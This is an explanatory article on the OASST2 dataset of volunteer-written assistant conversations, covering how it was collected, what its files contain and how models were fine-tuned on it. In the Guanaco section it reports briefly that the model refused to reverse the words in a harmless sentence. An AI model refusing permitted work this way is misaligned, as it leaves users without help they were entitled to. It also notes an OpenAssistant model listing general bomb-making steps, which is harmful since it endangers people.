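# OASST2: the second OpenAssistant release of conversations and rankings

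## What OASST2 is and how volunteers made it

OASST2 is a public dataset of conversations between people and an AI assistant, in which people normally also wrote the assistant's side. Volunteers typed the messages on a website, open-assistant.io, between January and November 2023. They also labelled one another's messages and ranked competing replies by preference, so that developers could use the data to turn a language model into a chatbot. The website belonged to OpenAssistant, a project of the German non-profit association LAION, whose earlier image datasets had helped make the image generator Stable Diffusion possible.

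OASST2 is the second release of conversations from the OpenAssistant project, and its last dataset. It extends the first release, OASST1, which came out in April 2023, with the messages of the following months. OASST2 has no paper of its own, and its documentation page, *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, links to the paper about OASST1. Most of what outsiders know about the collection process therefore comes from an account of the first release.

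### Why open researchers wanted human conversations

After its main training, a language model can continue text, but it needs further training to reliably answer questions or carry out requests. OpenAI described a recipe for this further training in its InstructGPT paper in early 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) adopted the recipe's three stages in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, the paper about OASST1.

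In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example replies and developers train the model to imitate them. Next, people compare several replies to the same message. Each comparison yields preference pairs, in which people judged one reply better than the other. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model produces replies to new prompts and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, a month after OASST1, trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one.

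All of this requires examples and comparisons, and the companies that had paid for good ones mostly kept them to themselves. Yannic Kilcher, one of OpenAssistant's founders, recalled in a Super Data Science Podcast interview, *OpenAssistant* (2023), that open developers had neither suitable base models nor datasets when ChatGPT came out, and that datasets were the main thing missing. Some groups were already using ChatGPT or similar models to generate training data. In their introduction, Kilcher and colleagues argue that this synthetic data is a poor substitute because it starts from a fixed list of instruction types and so lacks complexity and creativity, but they offer no measurement to support the claim. They also objected that as long as a handful of laboratories held the human data, nobody else could do much research on alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what people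 want from it.

### From January to December 2023

The news site The Decoder names four founders: Andreas Köpf, Huu Nguyen, Christoph Schuhmann and Kilcher, who runs a popular YouTube channel about machine learning. More than 20 developers, security specialists and others worked with them. Kilcher reported being "mostly the noisemaker" and said others did considerably more of the work.

One of OpenAssistant's principles, according to project documentation hosted by LAION, was to get a first version out quickly, while the momentum lasted. The project's planning slides, dated 4 January, set out the conversation trees, the three main tasks (reply, label, rank) and the leaderboards, and gave 15 January as the expected start of crowdsourcing. The oldest message in OASST2 dates from the evening of 16 January 2023.

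Three months later, on 15 April, *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!* (Kilcher, 2023) announced the first dataset, OASST1, and models trained on it. The announcement advertised more than 600,000 human-generated data points, which must include labels and rankings, since OASST1 holds about 161,000 messages.

Collection continued through the summer with less and less public news. By autumn some followers were angry. The GitHub user JuliaBonita, in *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, accused the team of promising a revolution and then going silent. A volunteer replied that funding such a project is hard, that everyone involved had a job and a life, and that an announcement had appeared on the project's Discord server on 28 September.

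Kilcher closed the project in a video on 24 October. Willison (2023) wrote in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that the team declared victory because other groups were already training on the data, and admitted that it could no longer justify the overhead of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams. In the GitHub thread, one of the organisers said that all the founders had other obligations and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to contribute or take over the management. The two explanations are compatible. JuliaBonita rejected the idea that money was the root cause and blamed poor leadership, arguing that support flows to teams that communicate, but the thread contains no evidence to test that claim.

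Volunteers kept writing for almost two weeks after the video. The last message in the full export of OASST2 dates from the morning of 5 November, and the last one in a finished tree dates from the day before.

OASST2 was on the hosting site Hugging Face by 24 December 2023, although the notice pointing to it on the project's GitHub page dates only from 6 January 2024. The commit history of the Hugging Face repository, OpenAssistant's *oasst2* (2023), shows that Köpf made the first commit on 24 December. That commit could have been empty, but Hugging Face's program for converting uploaded data into a standard table format produced its first files there the same day, so the repository already contained data.

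### How one tree grew

The basic unit of the collection is the message tree, which consists of an initial prompt and all the replies that branch from it. Any path that starts at the initial prompt is a thread, and it reads as an ordinary conversation in which a prompter and an assistant take turns. Volunteers rarely wrote a whole conversation. The organisers split the work into tasks, each with one message to write or one judgement to make, so the project lost little when a volunteer left. Volunteers could choose a type of task or let the site pick one at random, with probabilities that depended on what the trees needed at the time.

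A tree began when someone wrote an initial prompt. Writing prompts was far more popular than answering them, so to keep the site from filling up with unanswered prompts, a lottery decided which ones could grow into conversations. In the full OASST2 export, 44,550 of the 70,642 trees are single prompts still waiting to be drawn.

Each prompt also had to pass a review by three volunteers, who checked it for spam and breaches of the guidelines. Kilcher and colleagues say the lottery came before the review. The OASST2 files suggest the order may have been the reverse, because the export of accepted prompts includes many that had a positive review and were still in the lottery. If a prompt failed the review, its tree was marked aborted_low_grade and grew no further.

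A tree that passed entered its growing state, and the site began handing out reply tasks for it. According to the settings in the paper, a tree could be at most 5 levels deep, and a message could have at most 2 replies. The site asked for two assistant replies to each prompter message, so that volunteers could rank them, but only one prompter reply to each assistant message. The goal was 9 messages per tree, which is the total when the initial prompt gets two assistant replies, each of those gets one prompter follow-up, and each follow-up gets two assistant replies.

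Some volunteers wrote messages while others labelled them, judging one message at a time. Every reply needed 3 reviews. Labellers first decided whether the message was spam. They could then tag it as being in the wrong language, as containing personal information, hate speech or sexual content, or as inappropriate, and they rated qualities such as creativity and politeness on five-point scales. Initial prompts and assistant replies always got the full set of questions. Prompter replies got the full set only one time in ten and otherwise got only the mandatory questions, so later prompter messages have much less label information than the rest. The acceptance threshold for prompts and replies was a score of 0.6, but the paper does not explain how the site computed that score.

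Volunteers then ranked the competing replies. Each volunteer saw the conversation so far, with the replies below it, and dragged them into order from best to worst. Volunteers could also tick a box to mark all the replies as factually wrong. Once each reply had been included in 3 rankings, the software merged the volunteers' orders into one rank per reply, with 0 for the best. A tree with complete reviews and rankings received the state ready_for_export. These trees make up the part of OASST2 that its makers recommend for SFT and for training reward models.

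The site could also stop a tree before it was complete. If more than 25 volunteers skipped the chance to reply to a message, the site set the tree to `halted_by_moderator`, so a moderator may not have looked at a tree in this state. If a reply collected more than 4 red flags, the site deleted it. If an initial prompt collected more than 4, the site set the whole tree to `aborted_low_grade`.

Kilcher and colleagues note that these settings varied during the collection, but they print only one set and don't date it. The printed values may be from around 2 June 2023, when the training data for some of their models was exported. Documentation of the later months is incomplete. *Prepare oasst2 dataset*, a proposed addition to the project's code, includes a notebook with the steps for generating the release, and the dataset card explains the tree states but doesn't list the settings. The printed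 list caps waiting lottery prompts at 1,000 per language, but OASST2 has 41 languages and more than 44,000 waiting prompts, so that cap cannot have held for the whole period. The listed maximum of 100 active trees is also hard to reconcile with the 3,102 trees that were still growing when the site stopped.

### What the guidelines asked of a reply

LAION's *Guidelines* described how volunteers should write as the assistant. The assistant should be polite even to a rude user, friendly, and concise. It should present only information that credible sources support, admit when something is unverified, and ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. On medicine, law, chemistry and other risky subjects, the reply had to point out the dangers, remind the user that a language model makes mistakes, and advise seeing a professional before acting. When asked for an opinion, the assistant had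 to set out at least two common viewpoints without adopting any of them. Volunteers were also meant to remember that a language model cannot know some things, such as today's weather.

The rules prohibited text that broke German, British or American law, or the law where the volunteer lived. They also prohibited encouraging violence, helping with self-harm where there was reason to suspect that intent, and pasting in unedited text from elsewhere, with ChatGPT specifically named.

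This scheme left little room for outright refusal. Kilcher and colleagues say they modelled it on informed consent, so the assistant was meant to warn people properly and turn down only requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content. The rules for prompters also discouraged prompts that the assistant could only refuse. The paper reports that models trained on the data followed the guidelines to a high degree, but gives no figure. One of its sample replies shows a risk of this approach. When asked how to build a bomb, the OpenAssistant model warned about the danger but then listed some general steps. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model in the comparison, declined.

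The ranking rules matter most to people who train models on preferences. LAION's *Ranking assistant replies* put fulfilling the request and getting the facts right before everything else. A reply that admitted ignorance ranked below a correct one and above a wrong one. Rankers were to penalise missing warnings, sloppy formatting and padding, but not length itself. However, the organisers had added a progress bar under the box where volunteers typed assistant replies, to encourage longer messages.

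### Points, leaderboards and moderators

Volunteers were not paid, but they earned points, which gave them levels and places on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. They earned more points for an assistant reply than for a prompt because a reply took more effort, often including some research. The site also held back a large share of the points until other volunteers had reacted. Volunteers kept earning points for replies that others ranked highly, and could lose points for replies that others labelled as spam or voted down. This encouraged them to write well, or at least to write what other volunteers would like.

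The site gave moderators a leaderboard called the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their messages had received. Users far outnumbered moderators, and the Trollboard helped moderators decide whose messages to check first. They could delete one message or everything a user had written. The database kept deleted messages and marked them as deleted, and the project left them out of its training exports.

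Some volunteers copied text from ChatGPT, which threatened to turn a human-written dataset into a synthetic one. The team banned the users it caught, deleted their contributions, and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". That search could only find copied text that still contained such phrases. Kilcher and colleagues concede that their measures cannot have removed all the copied text and that anyone using the data may need to filter it further.

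They checked whether moderation removed the right messages, but only for OASST1. They ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on 74,781 messages in five languages and compared the 3,422 deleted messages with those that stayed. The deleted messages scored higher on average in all six categories, so the moderators and labellers tended to remove the more toxic material. Deleted messages averaged 1.39% for sexually explicit content and 1.97% for obscenity, compared with 0.18% and 0.57% for those that stayed. But even the deleted messages' averages were very low, and most were probably removed because they contained factual errors or bad grammar, or came below another deleted message. The comparison also cannot show how much harmful text the moderators missed, and the paper warns that some may remain.

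### Licence and consent

OASST2 is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the data, including commercially, as long as they keep the licence text and notices. In the podcast interview, Kilcher remembered the data licence as some form of Creative Commons, but the dataset card is more reliable than his recollection.

According to Kilcher and colleagues, contributors knew that their text would become public. A call for volunteers on LAION's blog asked for help collecting data for "the largest and most open alternative to ChatGPT". LAION's *Terms of Service*, which survive in a copy on another organisation's installation of the software, are narrower. They describe a portal for creating training data "for scientific purposes" and deny that text entered or generated there gives rise to any copyright, but they do not mention an open licence or commercial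 use by third parties. A volunteer who read only the terms would have known that the text was going to train an AI, but could have missed that any company would be free to build a product on it.

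## What the files and the contributor survey show

### Four files

OpenAssistant published the volunteers' work as four files. The all-trees file contains 208,584 messages in 70,642 trees, and the other three are extracts from it. The ready file contains the 135,174 messages of the 13,854 ready trees. The spam file contains 19,296 messages that moderators deleted or reviewers rejected, often for low quality or a wrong language tag. The prompts file contains 64,592 initial prompts that passed review. Anyone who loads OASST2 through Hugging Face's own software gets only the ready messages, in a flat table split 95% for training and 5% for validation.

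OpenAssistant describes the prompts file as covering only ready trees and prompts still waiting in the lottery. The file holds 64,592 prompts, but only 58,404 fit that description, so it must contain others. Adding the trees that were growing, in ranking or halted brings the total to 64,615, only 23 more than the file holds, so the file probably includes most of those too. Anyone who needs only unanswered prompts should select them by tree state from the all-trees file.

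According to Open-Assistant's *oasst data*, which documents the file format, a message needs only an identifier, its text, a role and a language tag. Each published message also has a code for the volunteer who wrote it, the time of writing, the number of reviews and their outcome, and a deletion flag. Each reply includes a reference to its parent message, so a user can rebuild the tree from the flat table. Assistant replies that were compared with others have a rank. The labels field gives the volunteers' average score for each question, from 0 to 1, and the number of volunteers who answered it. Another field gives the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and how often volunteers skipped a task involving the message.

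### Growth after April

OASST1 contains messages up to 12 April 2023, and OASST2 extends to 5 November. How much larger OASST2 is depends on which files one compares.

| | OASST1 | OASST2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in all trees | 161,443 | 208,584 | +29% |
| All trees | 66,497 | 70,642 | +6% |
| Lone prompts waiting in the lottery | 52,159 | 44,550 | −15% |
| Messages in ready trees | 88,838 | 135,174 | +52% |
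| Ready trees | 10,364 | 13,854 | +34% |

Nearly all the net growth was in finished conversations. The number of messages outside the ready trees rose only from 72,605 in OASST1 to 73,410 in OASST2. The number of prompts waiting in the lottery fell by 7,609 while only 4,145 new trees appeared, so the site must have been using prompts from before the first release.

Prompts that the lottery never selected make up 63% of the 70,642 trees in OASST2, so that total is a poor measure of how many conversations the dataset contains. For most purposes, the number to use is 13,854.

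Kilcher and colleagues report that OASST1 has 10,968 complete trees with 92,365 messages. They don't explain why their tree count differs slightly from the 10,364 in the ready file. The table uses the ready file for both releases.

### Languages

The ready file has messages in 28 languages, but nine languages account for 97% of the messages. The table shows those nine and three of the less common ones.

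| Language | OASST1, all trees | OASST2, all trees | OASST2, ready trees | Share of ready file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71,956 | 85,115 | 64,513 | 47.7% |
| Spanish | 43,061 | 47,513 | 28,199 | 20.9% |
| Russian | 9,089 | 15,990 | 13,935 | 10.3% |
| Chinese | 4,962 | 11,205 | 8,615 | 6.4% |
| German | 5,279 | 8,398 | 6,145 | 4.5% |
| French | 4,251 | 5,841 | 3,880 | 2.9% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 2,969 | 4,540 | 2,699 | 2.0% |
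| Thai | 3,042 | 3,236 | 1,560 | 1.2% |
| Catalan | 2,260 | 2,586 | 1,283 | 0.9% |
| Arabic | 666 | 1,274 | 80 | 0.06% |
| Korean | 1,553 | 1,635 | 24 | 0.02% |
| Swedish | 512 | 763 | 1 | under 0.01% |

Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large share of English to the project's origins among English-speaking open-source developers, and that of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. After April, more of the growth came from other languages. Chinese messages more than doubled and Russian messages rose by 76%, while Spanish messages rose by only 10%.

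The other 19 languages in the ready file account for 4,345 messages. Thirteen more languages, including Greek, Persian, Romanian and Galician, appear in the all-trees file but have no ready messages. Seven of the thirteen are among the 35 language tags on the dataset's page, so a developer who searches Hugging Face for Greek data can find OASST2 even though its default table contains no Greek.

In its less represented languages, OASST2 contains mostly prompts and few ready trees, probably because each tree took so much work. Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues published, a nine-message tree needed nine writing tasks, 27 reviews, and three rankings for each of its three sets of competing replies. People who could read the language had to do all 45 tasks. A handful of Korean speakers could write hundreds of prompts without finishing many trees.

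### What a user has to filter out

OpenAssistant describes the ready file as containing trees "without spam and deleted messages", but its own statistics for the file list 4,376 deleted messages. These messages reached users, as shown by the table on Hugging Face, which has 135,174 rows, the same as the total that includes them.

The messages to remove include those that failed review as well as the deleted ones. OpenAssistant counts "accepted" messages without defining the term, but the all-trees file has 19,296 messages that are not accepted, which is exactly the size of the spam file. An accepted message is therefore one that moderators left in place and reviewers did not reject. The ready file has 129,517 accepted messages. The remaining 5,657, or 4.2% of the file, are 4,376 deleted messages and 1,281 that failed review but were not deleted.

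The export program is a likely cause. According to Open-Assistant's format documentation, the program writes whole trees when someone exports all the ready ones, and separate messages when someone filters out spam or deleted messages. A whole tree would keep its rejected branches. The description may be out of date, since OpenAssistant used the same sentence for OASST1.

Users can filter out deleted messages and those that did not pass review by keeping only rows where `deleted` is false and `review_result` is true. They also need to drop everything below a removed message, since those replies would be missing part of their conversation. Ready-made tools may do only part of this. Forgather's *OpenAssistant Dataset*, a third-party loader for the OASST2 ready trees, excludes deleted messages by default but lists no setting for the review result. Filtering barely changes the comparison with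 OASST1. Even if every message in OASST1's ready file was acceptable, the number of accepted messages grew by at least 46%.

Accepted messages can still be bad. One ready tree, which began on 5 February 2023, early enough to be in either release, opens with a request to explain "monopsony", a market with a single buyer. Later in the tree, a prompter asks how regulators could stop such a buyer from abusing its power over employees, and one of the three replies instead discusses where to keep computer code. Another prompter asks for historical examples, and the only reply is about the heirs of the painter Bouguereau. The same volunteer wrote both replies, and both passed review.

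Reviewers had noticed the problem. The code reply scored 1 out of 1 on whether it failed its task, and the Bouguereau reply scored 0.75. Keeping only top-ranked replies would remove the code reply, which came last of three. The Bouguereau reply has no rank because it had no competitor, so only a filter on the labels would catch it. One tree isn't enough to tell how common such replies are, but its labels do contain information that the accepted flag leaves out.

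### Text that no volunteer wrote

OpenAssistant knowingly included some assistant messages written by language models. OASST1 had 8,576 of these synthetic messages across all its trees, about 5% of the total, and 152,867 messages from people. OpenAssistant gives no such count for OASST2, but most of the 8,576 are probably still in the all-trees file because the second release extends the first. Each message has a `synthetic` flag and a field for the model's name, so users can count or remove the synthetic messages in either file. Forgather's loader removes them by default.

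Volunteers treated synthetic replies much like any others. OpenAssistant illustrates the format with a sample message, a story by one of the project's early models. Three volunteers reviewed the story and gave it a middling quality score of 0.416, but it has rank 0, the best.

The flag does not identify text that volunteers secretly pasted from ChatGPT, because the site recorded it as the submitter's own work. A dataset with no messages flagged as synthetic can therefore still contain ChatGPT's answers. Besides the bans and the search for telltale phrases, Kilcher and colleagues encouraged volunteers to vote down generic replies, but a fluent, correct answer might well collect upvotes. They do not estimate how much copied text remains in either release.

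Prompts may have been affected too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, found "you to act as" among the frequent sequences in OASST1's prompts. Many prompt templates shared for ChatGPT open by telling it to act as some character or expert, and volunteers may have copied these templates or picked up the habit. This matters less than copied replies, because developers usually train a model to imitate only the assistant's side.

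### Who the volunteers were

Most of what is known about the contributors comes from a survey for the OASST1 paper. Kilcher and colleagues announced an online form on the project's Discord server and received 270 answers from a group of more than 13,500 volunteers. Of the respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Their education, knowledge of AI and reasons for taking part varied much more. For 111 of them, OpenAssistant was their first contribution to a community project.

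More than 95% of respondents were glad to have contributed, but this may largely reflect who saw the survey. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that the announcement reached people who were active on Discord at the time, and that active contributors were also more likely to respond. People who gave up on the site early probably never saw it. The less favorable answers are more informative for that reason. Even in this enthusiastic group, 41% found the tasks repetitive, and only 59% agreed that the messages they rated or ranked were of really high quality, while 11% disagreed.

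In their discussion of bias, Kilcher and colleagues apply the survey's figure of 89.1% male to all annotators. A survey of 2% of the volunteers, recruited through a chat server, can't support such a precise figure, although a large male majority is plausible. The survey also doesn't cover people who joined after it, and the later growth in Chinese and Russian may have changed the mix of contributors.

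The volunteers contributed very unevenly. Kilcher and colleagues plotted the contributions to OASST1 and found that a small number of heavy users had produced a significant part of the data. They expect the data to over-represent these users' values and interests. The monopsony tree is a small example of this unevenness. Eight volunteers wrote its 12 messages, and two of them wrote three each. One of the two wrote the prompt "Now explain it to a dog" as a follow-up to an explanation of the term that they had written themselves as the assistant.

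The team suggests that more constrained tasks, such as starting a conversation from a random Wikipedia page, could reduce the influence of the volunteers' own interests. They also call for research on the effect of uneven contributions. Users of OASST2 can use the volunteer codes to limit how many messages they take from any one person.

### Toxicity

In the check of OASST1's moderation, Detoxify gave the 3,422 deleted messages an average toxicity score of 4.6% and the 71,359 kept messages an average of 1.0%. Kilcher and colleagues take the gap as evidence that moderation worked, but about 20 times as many messages were kept as deleted. If each score is the probability that a message is toxic, which the team did not test, the averages imply about 160 toxic messages among those deleted and about 700 among those kept. The actual numbers could be quite different, because programs like Detoxify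 can give many harmless messages a small score.

The team also compared Detoxify's scores with the volunteers' labels on 115,153 messages. Each Detoxify category correlated with at least one of the human labels for hate speech, sexual content and inappropriate messages, and each of those labels correlated with at least one category. This is a weak form of agreement. The label for inappropriate messages is also a poor measure of toxicity, because the guidelines told volunteers to mark a prompt as "not appropriate" if it lacked a clear request, so a polite message could receive the label.

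OASST2 includes Detoxify scores for 111,448 of its ready messages. This is almost exactly the number in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, the five languages for which the team used the program. The other 18% of the file, including all or nearly all of the Chinese and German, has no scores. A developer who filters by toxicity score has to decide what to do with these messages, which go unchecked if they are kept by default.

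Kilcher and colleagues respond to concerns about unsafe content by saying that anyone can filter open data publicly. They also say that Detoxify alone is a poor guide to what to remove, because average scores are low. They recommend using the models they trained on the data only for academic research.

### Topics and overlap with tests

The prompts cover a wide range of subjects. To identify topics in the English part of OASST1, Kilcher and colleagues used a program that groups words by how often they occur together. They settled on 33 topics, including cooking, biology, music and quantum physics.

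Zhang and colleagues measured variety another way. They converted English prompts from seven datasets into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated the prompts' average distance from the centre of their own dataset. OASST1 scored 0.79, the same as ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared. A collection of business prompts scored 0.50. OASST1 and ShareGPT also had the most similar vocabulary of any two datasets compared.

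Zhang and colleagues attribute the similarity to both datasets containing conversations between people and language models. That is mostly wrong for OASST1, because volunteers normally wrote both sides. A better explanation is that the volunteers wrote the sort of thing people ask a real assistant, which was the project's aim.

Some of what the contributors wrote also appears in the tests that developers use to compare models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes how its developers checked their training data against such tests. They removed 97 of the 7,125 examples in a subset of OASST1, or 1.36%, close to the 1.27% they removed from another set of chat data. Some of the matches may be false alarms, which the developers found to be common in multilingual data. The overlap is small, but a model trained on the unfiltered conversations may already have seen a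 few of the test questions.

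## Fine-tuning experiments on the conversations

Language models learn from sequences of text, so developers have to split OASST2's conversation trees into threads before using them for SFT. Developers have made between 4,692 and 48,864 training examples from the release, depending on which languages and replies they kept.

### From a tree to training examples

An invented example tree has nine messages, the number that the site aimed for. It opens with the prompt "How do I keep bread fresh?" Reply A (rank 0) recommends a bread box, and reply B (rank 1) recommends the fridge. A prompter responds to A with "Can I freeze it?", and another responds to B with "Doesn't it go hard?" Volunteers write two replies to each follow-up, and rank A1 above A2 and B1 above B2.

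The tree contains four complete threads, one for each final reply. A developer who keeps only top-ranked replies gets a single thread, from the opening prompt through A and "Can I freeze it?" to A1. B1 is the best answer to its question, but it is excluded because it follows the weaker reply B. A developer who keeps the two best replies at each level gets all four threads. Reply A then appears in two of them, so the model trains on it twice.

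The developer then joins the messages of a thread into one text. Kilcher and colleagues put a marker before each message to show whether the prompter or the assistant is speaking, and another after it to show where it ends. OpenAssistant later switched to ChatML, a similar format from OpenAI, because users asked for it.

During training, the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct token a lower probability. Developers usually mask the prompter's text, which means that only the assistant's tokens count:

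loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens), summed over the assistant's tokens

Suppose the opening prompt has 8 tokens, reply A has 40, the follow-up has 6 and reply A1 has 30. Not counting the markers, the model takes all 84 tokens as input, but only the 70 in the two replies contribute to the loss, so it is trained to produce the replies and not the prompts.

Forgather's loader for OASST2 instead starts at the opening prompt and walks down the tree at random, choosing replies with better quality labels more often. By default it keeps English threads of two to seven messages. The resulting training data includes some weaker replies, but also good answers on branches that a top-ranked selection discards.

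Ready-made selections save developers this work, but their descriptions need checking. *Dataset Card for "oasst2_top1_en"* describes 5,419 English conversations as the "top 1%" of OASST2, which can't be right because OASST2 has only 13,854 ready trees in all languages. "Top 1" almost certainly means the best-ranked reply. Another curated set of top-ranked English conversations from OASST2 has nearly the same description but contains 4,692 conversations.

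### OpenAssistant's own models

The project's early results are now mainly of historical interest. Kilcher and colleagues compared their models with the base models they started from, using the average score on seven tests of reading, common sense and school science.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After SFT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 60.33 | 60.28 | −0.05 |
| Falcon-40B, top-ranked threads only | 72.29 | 74.04 | +1.75 |
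| Falcon-40B, mixed with other datasets | 72.29 | 74.40 | +2.11 |
| LLaMA-30B | not given | 68.03 | unknown |

"OpenAssistant Conversations – Democratizing Large Language Model Alignment" concludes that models trained on the conversations consistently outperform their base models. The Pythia result contradicts this, although a fall of 0.05 is too small to mean that training did any harm. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 65-billion-parameter base model, which scored 67.24. That is a good sign, but without a score for the 30-billion-parameter base model, the gain from fine-tuning is unknown. Only the Falcon model trained solely on top-ranked threads clearly improved on its base model.

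These tests also measure mostly what a model knows, while SFT is meant to change how it answers. In a contest where a language model judged the replies, the same Falcon model was rated 1192, above ChatGPT's 1110. On a programming test, it scored 0.09 against ChatGPT's 0.72. Mixing in other datasets raised the programming score to 0.13 but lowered the contest rating to 1053. Training on conversations alone seems to have taught the model to answer in a way the judge liked, but given it little skill at programming.

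Both Falcon models learned partly from data collected between OASST1, which ends on 12 April 2023, and OASST2, although the paper presents them as OASST1 models. According to OpenAssistant's *Open-Assistant Falcon 40B SFT OASST-TOP1 Model*, the model trained on top-ranked threads used an export from 6 May. The model trained on a mixture of data used one from 2 June, keeping the two best replies in 20 languages, with no Chinese or Thai. These 29,899 threads made up about a third of the mixture.

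The project's later model used still newer data. According to OpenAssistant's *Open-Assistant Llama2 70B SFT v10*, the team first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on about 794,000 examples, mostly synthetic instructions and programming tasks. It then "polished" the model on 11,441 top-ranked threads from an export of 23 July. These threads contained 5.3 million tokens, compared with 376 million in the first stage. The model card gives no scores from before and after the polishing, so it does not show whether the volunteers' conversations improved the model.

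On 25 August, OpenAssistant exported 13,627 top-ranked threads, 12,947 for training and 680 for validation. If each came from a different tree, volunteers had already finished at least 98% of the trees that ended up in OASST2's ready file. A model trained on this export would be close to one trained on OASST2.

### Guanaco and the argument about quality

The best-known experiment with OASST1 came from outside the project. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) presented a way to fine-tune a large model on a single graphics card by compressing the base model's weights to four bits each and training only a small set of added weights. They used it to train LLaMA models on eight instruction datasets and called the OASST1 versions Guanaco.

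The QLoRA paper trained Guanaco on the top-ranked reply at every level of each OASST1 conversation tree. The appendix lists 9,209 examples, but the published training file has 9,846. The larger figure is 95% of the 10,364 trees in OASST1's ready file, so the training file probably contains one thread per tree, with the other 5% of trees set aside for testing.

The team had GPT-4 score each model's replies to 80 chat prompts, and expressed each model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT's. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The table shows some of the results for LLaMA-13B.

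| Training data | Examples | Chat score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.9 |
| OASST1 (Guanaco) | 9,209 | 90.4% | 46.4 |
| Alpaca | 51,942 | 69.4% | 47.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 62.5% | 44.6 |
| FLAN v2 | about 450,000 | 47.0% | 51.4 |

Dettmers and colleagues conclude that the quality of a dataset matters far more than its size. I would not draw so strong a conclusion from this table alone, and they don't always do so either.

 

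FLAN v2 consists of 1,836 mostly academic tasks turned into instructions, and OASST1 consists of conversations. Each did best of the four datasets in the table on the test that resembled it. These results better support a claim Dettmers and colleagues make elsewhere in the paper, that a dataset's suitability for the task matters more than its size. They also tested size by cutting three large datasets to between 50,000 and 150,000 examples. The average MMLU score changed by less than one point, but this test did not include OASST1 or measure chat performance.

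The largest Guanaco model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's chat score, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. On 953 prompts from OASST1's validation data, GPT-4 rated ChatGPT slightly higher, at 1015 to Guanaco's 1008. Rankings also depended on the judge. On the 80 chat prompts, human raters placed the smallest Guanaco third among eight systems, while GPT-4 placed it last. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 volunteer-written conversations could make a capable base model into a good chatbot by 2023 standards, but the scores are too uncertain to show that it equalled ChatGPT.

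Some of Guanaco's behavior matches LAION's guidelines. When a user asked for the time, it replied that it had no access to real-time information, as volunteers were supposed to do. But it also refused to reverse the words in a harmless sentence, although the guidelines didn't call for refusing such a request.

Dettmers and colleagues did not mask the prompter's text when they trained Guanaco. On four other datasets, masking had raised the average MMLU score from 37.5 to 38.6, but they did not test its effect on chat.

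### A controlled test in Finnish

In *Got Compute, but No Data*, Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025) ran a controlled experiment on OASST2 to find out how much Finnish data a model needs to follow instructions in Finnish. OASST2's ready file has only 138 Finnish messages, so they had to make their own Finnish data.

Researchers used Poro 34B, the English and Finnish model they planned to fine-tune, to translate the curated set of 4,692 English conversations into Finnish. After cleaning, 4,399 Finnish conversations remained. The researchers then fine-tuned Poro on seven mixtures, each with all the English conversations and a different share of the Finnish ones.

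They tested the results with IFEval, a set of prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as including a certain keyword or formatting the answer as JSON. They translated the prompts with DeepL, a commercial service, and removed 31 that required a language other than English, leaving 510.

| Share of Finnish data used | English accuracy | Finnish accuracy | Replies in Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
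| 0% | 36.39% | 31.41% | 47.45% |
| 10% | 39.97% | 32.69% | 90.00% |
| 20% | 37.67% | 28.60% | 93.52% |
| 40% | 39.20% | 30.90% | 96.27% |
| 60% | 39.20% | 32.95% | 94.90% |
| 80% | 38.56% | 33.84% | 96.27% |
| 100% | 39.97% | 34.48% | 95.68% |

The last column gives the share of replies to Finnish prompts that were in Finnish. Training on the first 10% of the Finnish data, around 400 conversations, nearly doubled this share, an effect far too large to be chance. The remaining 90% added less than six percentage points.

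The gain in accuracy is much less certain. Finnish accuracy rose by about three points between the first and last rows, but it fell below where it started with 20% and 40% of the data. English accuracy varied by more than three points even though every mixture contained the same English conversations. Zosa and colleagues treat those English scores as comparable. Each model was also trained for three passes over its data, so training with all the Finnish conversations lasted almost twice as long as training with none.

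Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the model replies in Finnish, which a Finnish user would care about. The model trained only on English scored 31.41% in Finnish even though more than half its replies were in another language, because a reply can satisfy many of the instructions in any language.

Zosa and colleagues read the 22 replies from the last model that their language detector had not classified as Finnish, and found that 19 mixed Finnish with other languages. The model tended to mix Finnish and English when a prompt asked for JSON or a similar format, probably because the translation had left code blocks, including their English comments, unchanged.

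They left the prompter's text unmasked by default and tested masking separately. Masking lowered Finnish accuracy from 34.48% to 32.56% and barely changed English accuracy. Given how much the scores varied between mixtures, this is weak evidence against masking. The experiment also had no run on OASST1 or any other conversation dataset, so it shows how much translated OASST2 data Poro needed, but not whether OASST2 was better than the alternatives.

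### Mixtures and translations

Other developers used OASST2 as one of many training datasets. The best-documented case is *Salamandra*, a family of open models from Spain. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) lists 272,869 instructions for training the 2B and 7B chat models, of which 48,864 (18%) came from OASST2. OASST2 was the largest human-written dataset in the mixture and supplied 38% of the Spanish instructions.

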